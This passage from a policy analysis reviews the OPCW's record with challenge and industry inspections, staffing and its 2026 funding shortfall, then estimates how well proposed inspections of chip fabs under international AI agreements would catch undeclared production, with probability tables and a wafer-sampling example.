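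In January 2026 Syria's new authorities gave the OPCW 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages, on top of about 6,000 documents its teams had collected the year before. If Assad's officials ever considered using a civilian factory, their reasons for using one or deciding against it might be in those boxes.

### Why no state has requested a challenge inspection

The Convention provides for challenge inspections to deal with undeclared sites. No state had requested one by 2021, and none did in 2024. No request appears to have become public since then, despite accusations of chemical attacks in the wars in Ukraine and Sudan.

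The United States has publicly accused Russia and Iran of violating the Convention, but has never asked for an inspection of a particular building in either country. A request would have to name the place and explain the concern, which might reveal a spy or a satellite's abilities.

A state requesting a challenge inspection would have to be confident that inspectors would find something. Under Part X of the Verification Annex, the accused state can keep the team outside the site for up to 108 hours (four and a half days) after it lands, and then use "managed access" to limit what inspectors see inside. That is long enough to move a small stock of weapons, although traces might remain in the building. If inspectors found nothing, the accused government would claim that the OPCW had cleared it, and later accusations would be harder to make.

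The accuser takes other risks too. The accused state could respond by requesting an inspection of a sensitive site in the accuser's territory. The Executive Council can consider making the accuser pay for a request that the Council judges abusive. Since nobody has used the procedure in nearly thirty years, the first request would itself be a diplomatic event. Requests would probably cause much less offence if governments made them every year.

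Governments have also involved the OPCW in less confrontational ways. Ukraine has asked for three technical assistance visits, in which experts help a state identify a chemical on its own territory. Each time, two independent laboratories confirmed CS, a tear gas that the treaty bans in warfare, in samples Ukraine had collected near the front line. The visits were not meant to establish who had used it. Russia asked for a visit in July 2025 and was still discussing the terms with the Secretariat in March 2026. In Syria, the special missions did much of what a challenge inspection would have done, but over a far longer period.

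These alternatives depend on an invitation or on the agreement of many other governments. A technical assistance visit takes place in the state that requests it, so it can't reach a secret laboratory in the state under suspicion.

The Secretariat still prepares for challenge inspections. In July 2025, the OPCW (2025) reported that it had assigned inspectorate staff to organise exercises and to lead these inspections, investigations of alleged use and technical assistance visits. The staff practise negotiating access, handling evidence and interviewing witnesses. Their experience of real missions comes from places such as Syria and Ukraine, where the host had at least formally accepted them. It is unknown how a team would fare against a government that wanted to keep it out.

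Governments have made many accusations without requesting a challenge inspection, so a government with a secret site has good reason to think that none will come. This weakens the argument that the procedure may discourage cheating even if nobody uses it.

### Staff, cost and the 2026 shortfall

Most OPCW employees can serve no more than seven years, because member states wanted to share the jobs among many nationalities and avoid creating a permanent bureaucracy. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, so the limit requires it to replace roughly 14 a year and train the newcomers.

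The limit also prevents inspectors from getting to know the plants. At the 2024 rate, an OCPF waits an average of 32 years between visits, so the same inspector will almost never return. Even at a Schedule 2 site, the same inspector will rarely visit more than twice. The organisation has to rely on its files for knowledge of each plant. It is also losing inspectors who have worked at real weapons facilities, and their number will keep falling now that the declared stockpiles are gone.

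Special missions compete with industry inspections for the same expertise. In 2024 the missions took 820 inspector-days, compared with 2,223 for all 200 industry inspections. The work in Syria has grown since.

The OPCW's 2026 budget allocates €33.2 million to verification, or about €158,000 for each of the 210 approved industry inspections. This is an upper limit on the cost of an inspection, because the money also pays for weapons-related inspections and other verification work. Industry inspections accounted for 63 per cent of inspector-days in 2024. If they account for the same share of the verification budget, each costs about €100,000.

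An extra inspection costs much less than the average one. The OPCW's verification budget rises by less than €1 million between 2026 and 2027, while the number of industry inspections rises by 31. That is about €31,000 for each additional inspection, although other costs may also have changed between the two years. Most of the expense seems to be trained staff, equipment and offices, which the OPCW pays for whether or not inspectors travel. Cutting visits is therefore an inefficient way to save money. The Secretariat already limits travel costs by sending teams to more than one site on the same trip, which it did on 54 missions in 2024.

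In November 2025, 32 member states were in arrears. Even if they eventually pay, money that arrives too late in the year can't fund that year's activities, so it appears in the accounts as a surplus. The surplus for 2023 was about €3.4 million, enough for many extra inspections if it had arrived in time.

The shortfall in 2026 is much more serious. Koblentz warned in October that the United States had halted its funding for work to find and destroy chemical weapons. A month later, the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget, mainly because the United States, its largest contributor, had not paid its full share (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). The organisation might have to pause destroying munitions in Syria just when it finally has access to them.

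About €20 million was outstanding. The OPCW's reserve for such gaps, the Working Capital Fund, has a target level of only €8 million to €9 million, so even a full reserve would have covered less than half of the shortfall. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026) adds that Dallafior saw a risk that the OPCW would stop operations from 1 January to avoid taking on commitments it could not pay for.

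She ordered all units to suspend operations in December, which suggests that the order covers industry inspections. If the Secretariat had spread the year's 210 inspections evenly, about 17 would have fallen in that month. Announcing the suspension may do more damage than the lost visits, because it let every declared plant in the world know that inspectors were unlikely to come before the new year.

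## Whether such inspections would catch undeclared chip production

No arms control agreement has yet sent international inspectors into a fab to check how many chips it makes. Estimates of whether they would catch an undeclared production run must therefore rely on published proposals, the record of other treaties and some arithmetic.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements, which pay less attention to fabs than to the data centres where chips end up. Seven would use on-site inspectors to check how chips are used, but only three include inspections of fabs. Three is a slight undercount, because the paper classifies some plans for monitoring fabs as chip production tracking, which six of the eight include.

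### What the proposals borrow from other treaties

Baker proposed an early scheme in 2023, mostly using methods that nuclear inspectors already had. To catch a fab that under-reported its output, inspectors would put instruments on the chip-making machines or their power supply, track the fab's purchases of materials and continuously monitor everything that left the site. To catch undeclared machines, they would also compare the building with its declared layout. They would make many of their visits at short notice and at random times. Baker presented the scheme as evidence that familiar methods could work, and stressed that it was not a policy recommendation.

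Baker judged that the main combination of these measures could catch each attempted violation at least 90 per cent of the time. The estimate draws on the nuclear record, and nobody appears to have tested it at a fab. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, and inspectors at a fab's gate would need an equally reliable way to tell what was in each box.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, cite the OPCW's routine visits as a precedent for inspecting fabs. They add that inspectors could work out a fab's maximum output from its floor area and number of lithography machines. Inspectors could also examine a sample of chips, perhaps midway through production, to see whether the chips had the features an agreement required.

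An upper limit on output would expose a fab that declared only half of what it made. But it would not reveal a small undeclared run, because even a very good estimate of a fab's capacity could be wrong by several per cent.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add cameras, employee interviews and audits of the fab's inventory. They rate this kind of inspection as highly feasible and think it could be ready in less than a year. Their rating covers whether governments could set up the inspections, not how much the inspectors would notice. For agreements that require special security features on chips, they also suggest that a small group of experts from each country review the designs, then check a few randomly chosen chips against them.

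The most demanding proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would have an international body track every AI chip from fabrication until installation in a monitored data centre. The body would also monitor the plants that package AI chips and those that make memory for them. A council led by the United States and China could limit the number of AI chips made each year.

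The draft uses the Chemical Weapons Convention mainly as a precedent for declaring dangerous facilities and for bringing private companies under a treaty. Its model for monitoring factories is the 1987 treaty that established the American inspection post at Votkinsk. That treaty let inspectors weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Scher and colleagues accept that chips are harder to inspect, because nobody can tell what a chip does by looking at it.

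If inspectors could not track a fab's output, the draft would require the fab to stop making AI chips until they could. This is much tougher than anything in the OPCW's industry inspections, where a chemical plant keeps running even if inspectors record an uncertainty. The rule gives a fab's owner a strong commercial reason to help inspectors, but a mistaken finding could cost the owner a great deal of money.

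*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) also draws on the OPCW and the IAEA, and proposes production quotas and a global register of chips. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), its production controls follow the manufacturing rules for medicines, which require companies to document how they make their products.

Other recent proposals focus on chip designs. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests inspections to confirm that a fab makes only authorised designs or stays below a maximum number of chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes enlisting companies that sell chip design software, such as Synopsys and Cadence, and having independent laboratories take finished chips apart to estimate their performance. Inspectors could compare wafers with a list of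 authorised designs, but this would not expose undeclared chips that had the same design as the declared ones, because only the number of chips would be wrong.

### Continuous monitoring or visits

Andersson Sundén and colleagues would use visits to back up remote monitoring. They studied 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties and found that international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly. Their proposed AI inspectorate would continuously collect data on power grids, semiconductor exports and the use of cloud computing. Inspectors would visit when something looked odd or a member state asked, and would routinely visit the most important sites. Some anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no government would have to make an accusation.

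This arrangement suits data centres better than fabs. A new data centre draws a lot of extra power, but a fab uses roughly the same amount whichever chips it makes. Continuous monitoring of a fab would have to be done from inside, using machine logs, cameras and the software that tracks each box of wafers. Much of that data already exists, but it belongs to the company under inspection, so inspectors would still have to visit to check that it matched the wafers.

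### How the odds build up over repeated visits

An average "other chemical production facility" (OCPF) had about a 4 per cent chance of being inspected in a year, at the rate Gulay and Forman reported for 2015. If inspectors had a 50 per cent chance of noticing a violation on each visit, the chance of discovery would be about 2 per cent a year, or 18 per cent over ten years. These figures assume that every plant is equally likely to be inspected, but the OPCW uses a weighted draw.

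If inspectors visited a fab twice a year with the same chance of success, they would miss an undeclared run both times in only one case out of four. The chance of discovery within a year would be 75 per cent. The general formula is:

chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − chance that one visit notices)^number of visits

The advantage over chemical plants comes entirely from the number of visits, and it shrinks quickly if each visit notices little.

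| Chance that one visit notices the violation | Average OCPF, over ten years | Fab with two visits, in one year | Fab with four visits, in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 75% | 94% |
| 25% | 9% | 44% | 68% |
| 10% | 4% | 19% | 34% |
| 5% | 2% | 10% | 19% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 2% | 4% |

If each visit had a 5 per cent chance of catching a violation, a fab visited four times a year would face about the same risk of being caught in one year as an average chemical plant faced in ten, assuming visits to the chemical plant caught violations half the time. That would be a poor result for a much more intrusive system.

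The table assumes that the undeclared run continues all year, that managers cannot predict the visits and that every visit has the same chance of success. Its least realistic assumption is that the visits are independent, so that a failure on one does not change the chance of success on the next.

### When visits fail for the same reason

Suppose that half of all undeclared runs are easy to notice and half are hard. If a visit catches an easy one 90 per cent of the time and a hard one 10 per cent of the time, the average is still 50 per cent. But two visits would catch 59 per cent of all runs, compared with 75 per cent if every run had the same 50 per cent chance of being caught on each visit. Four visits would catch 67 per cent instead of 94 per cent. Inspectors would find most of the easy runs on the first visits, and the runs left for later visits would mostly be hard ones that they would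 probably miss again.

Inspectors at a fab would probably face this problem. If they had no reliable way to tell which chip a wafer carried, sending a second team with the same equipment would help little. Baker's scheme is better in this respect because it combines several methods. Three methods that each caught 30 per cent of runs would together catch about 66 per cent if they failed for unrelated reasons. But machine instruments, purchase records and wafer counts all measure how much a fab makes, so they could all miss a run that left the total unchanged.

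Employees could provide a different kind of evidence, because some engineers would know which product they were making. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for many purposes, including checks on chip production. The Convention's industry inspections make poor use of this source, since a government representative attends every interview. A fab agreement would need private interviews and protection for whistleblowers, and some governments would find both harder to accept than cameras.

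The table also leaves out false alarms. Suppose inspectors visit 40 fabs four times a year and wrongly report a problem on 5 per cent of visits to honest fabs. If one fab is cheating and each visit to it has a 50 per cent chance of detecting this, inspectors will raise about two real alarms and eight false ones that year. Governments might start to dismiss alarms if four out of five were false, and companies would resent the investigations. The first chemical sampling missions had a much higher rate of false matches.

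### A fab with 2 per cent of its wafers undeclared

Suppose the same fab, which starts 30,000 wafers a month, puts undeclared AI chips on 2 per cent of them, or 600 wafers. At 30 good chips per wafer, slightly fewer than in the earlier examples, it would produce 18,000 large undeclared chips a month, or 216,000 a year. A set of 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues. At that price, a year's undeclared chips would be worth about $6.75 billion.

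The IAEA designs nuclear inspections to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of material, roughly the amount a state would need for one bomb, before the state could turn it into a weapon. For plutonium, that quantity is 8 kilograms.

Governments have not agreed on such a figure for AI chips, and choosing one would be difficult. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored data centres. It would also ban using more than 10^24 calculations to train an AI system. Under the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s would take two years to reach that limit. 18,000 undeclared chips would reach it in less than 16 hours if they were as powerful as H100s and worked together as efficiently.

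The undeclared run looks small compared with the number of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. A month's run would add less than 0.1 per cent to this total, and a year's about 1 per cent. The run would be a serious violation of an agreement meant to stop any secret training of powerful systems, but it might be tolerable under one meant only to keep two countries' total computing power roughly equal.

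The choice of a significant quantity also determines how quickly inspectors have to work. The next table shows how long the fab, starting 600 undeclared wafers a month, would take to start enough for a significant quantity.

| Possible significant quantity | Wafers needed | Time to start them |
|---|---|---|
| 16 chips | 1 | Less than 2 hours |
| 1,000 chips | 34 | Less than 2 days |
| 10,000 chips | 334 | 17 days |
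| 100,000 chips | 3,334 | 5½ months |

The wafers then need about three months to go through the fab, which gives inspectors more time. A run of 10,000 chips would take about 107 days from the start of the first wafer to the completion of the last. With a visit roughly every three months, inspectors would come once or twice in that time. If each visit had an independent 50 per cent chance of detecting the run, they would catch it before it was complete 50 to 75 per cent of the time. For 100,000 chips, they would come two or three times, and the chance would rise to between 75 and 88 per cent.

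Inspectors would need four visits in those 107 days, or about one every four weeks, to have at least a 90 per cent chance of catching the smaller run in time. Improving what each visit could detect might be cheaper than adding visits.

### Testing wafers

At any time the fab would hold about 90,000 unfinished wafers, 1,800 of them undeclared. Suppose that inspectors could pick wafers at random from this whole stock and reliably identify the chip on each one. A sample of 114 wafers would give them a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one undeclared wafer. If the test recognised an undeclared wafer only half the time, they would need 230 wafers for the same chance. Either sample is less than 0.3 per cent of the stock, and a single visit with such sampling would be more useful than several years of tours.

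Random sampling works well here because 2 per cent is a fairly large share. If only 30 wafers a month were undeclared, or 0.1 per cent, inspectors would have to test about 2,300 wafers for a 90 per cent chance of finding one. Those 30 wafers would yield 900 chips a month. Negotiators would therefore have to agree on a significant quantity before deciding how many wafers inspectors should test.

It is still an open question whether anyone could build such a test. Scher and colleagues write that AI chips are "easily differentiated" from the smartphone chips that some of the same processes produce, because AI chips have a large amount of high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in AI. This is probably true of finished products, but the memory consists of separate chips that a packaging plant adds after the wafer leaves the fab. The specialised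 circuits are on the wafer, but inspectors could confirm this only by examining the secret design.

Checks at the packaging plant may therefore be easier than checks at the fab. Inspectors could also compare memory makers' sales with the number of AI chips that fabs declared, much as OPCW inspectors compare a plant's raw materials with its output. An H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 18,000 similar chips would need about 90,000 stacks. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory, and TSMC does most of the advanced packaging.

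A recent case shows why wafer counts are not enough. The Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. At 30 chips a wafer, that would be about 67,000 wafers, more than two months' production at the example fab. US export controls barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei, but the wafers appeared in its books as ordinary orders, so an inspector who checked only whether the wafer accounts balanced would have found nothing wrong.

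The case became public in October 2024, after the Canadian company TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC chip inside. That supports examining finished chips, although Huawei already had the chips by then. Inspectors who knew the design and the customer might have asked much earlier why a little-known company needed so many AI chips.

### Chips that already exist

Even perfect fab inspections would cover only new chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) uses the IAEA's distinction between checking that a declaration is correct and checking that it is complete. Fab inspectors could help show that a fab's declaration was correct, but not that a country had declared all the chips it already owned.

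This gap could be much larger than the undeclared run in the example. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the owners of the remaining 3.4 million as a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones. The example fab would need more than 15 years to make that many undeclared chips. Most of these owners probably aren't hiding chips, but a government that wanted a secret stockpile might find it easier to leave existing chips out of its declaration than to divert new ones from an inspected fab.

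Fab inspections would become more valuable over time, because AI chips typically last only a few years. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that tracking new chips is feasible today, partly because governments could halt production at a handful of plants if tracking failed. They expect the search for existing chips to fail first, as smaller groups of chips become powerful enough to matter.

### Where fabs are easier to inspect

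The strongest reason to expect better results at fabs is that there are so few of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that fewer than two dozen plants were making chips more advanced than the 14-nanometre generation in 2023. Scher and colleagues estimate that only two or three plants can run the TSMC process behind most AI chips.

With 24 fabs, weekly visits to each one would total 1,248 a year, less than half the IAEA's yearly total. A permanent team of 30 at each fab, the size of the American team at Votkinsk, would need 720 inspectors, about seven times as many as the OPCW has. Employing them would be expensive for an organisation like the OPCW, but the cost would be small compared with the value of the chips.

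The number of fabs may not stay so low. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests that today's concentration could weaken significantly by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends using export controls to preserve the concentration, and allowing chip-making equipment only into places likely to accept verification later. This would keep inspections manageable, but it would also protect the companies that already lead the market. Countries without advanced fabs might see that protection as a reason to reject the agreement.

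### Where fabs are harder to inspect

An undeclared AI chip may be identical to a declared one. Finding sarin at a pesticide factory would by itself be strong evidence of a violation, but inspectors who found an AI chip at a fab that openly makes AI chips would have to show that it was missing from the fab's accounts. Andersson Sundén and colleagues cite this contrast to argue that the dual-use problem is harder for AI. But much of the OPCW's industry work concerns lawful chemicals like phosgene, so fabs and chemical plants are more alike in this respect than the comparison with sarin suggests.

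Technology also changes faster in the chip industry than in the chemical industry. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the Convention's 1997 procedures still largely work, while AI capabilities change significantly every 6 to 24 months. Fab inspectors could count wafers in much the same way for decades, but any test that identified a chip would need an update for each new generation. In *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), Wasil, Barnett and colleagues conclude from five earlier security arrangements that an AI agreement's governing body would need strong technical experts to keep up.

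The higher stakes would make cheating more tempting. A government might compare what it would gain from a successful run with what it would lose if caught. With an 18 per cent chance of discovery, cheating is worthwhile on average unless the loss is more than four and a half times the gain. With a 75 per cent chance, the loss needs to be only a third of the gain to make cheating not worthwhile. A government that expected AI chips to decide a war might value success so highly that no realistic penalty would deter it. Inspections could still warn other governments in time to respond.

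Wasil, Barnett and colleagues expect states to allow more transparency as they come to see AI as more dangerous. But they also note that the United States rejected a proposed verification method for biological weapons because of concerns about proprietary information. Chip companies could raise the same objection to a wafer test, and they have more money at risk.

Finally, the inspectorate would have to find qualified people. OPCW and IAEA inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Fab inspectors would need different skills from AI engineers, and the pay gap for chip-making engineers is probably smaller.

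Paying 720 inspectors $250,000 each would cost $180 million a year, about twice the OPCW's entire budget but less than 3 per cent of the value of the chips that the example fab could divert in a year. Finding 720 qualified people whom both the United States and China would allow into their fabs would be harder than paying their salaries.
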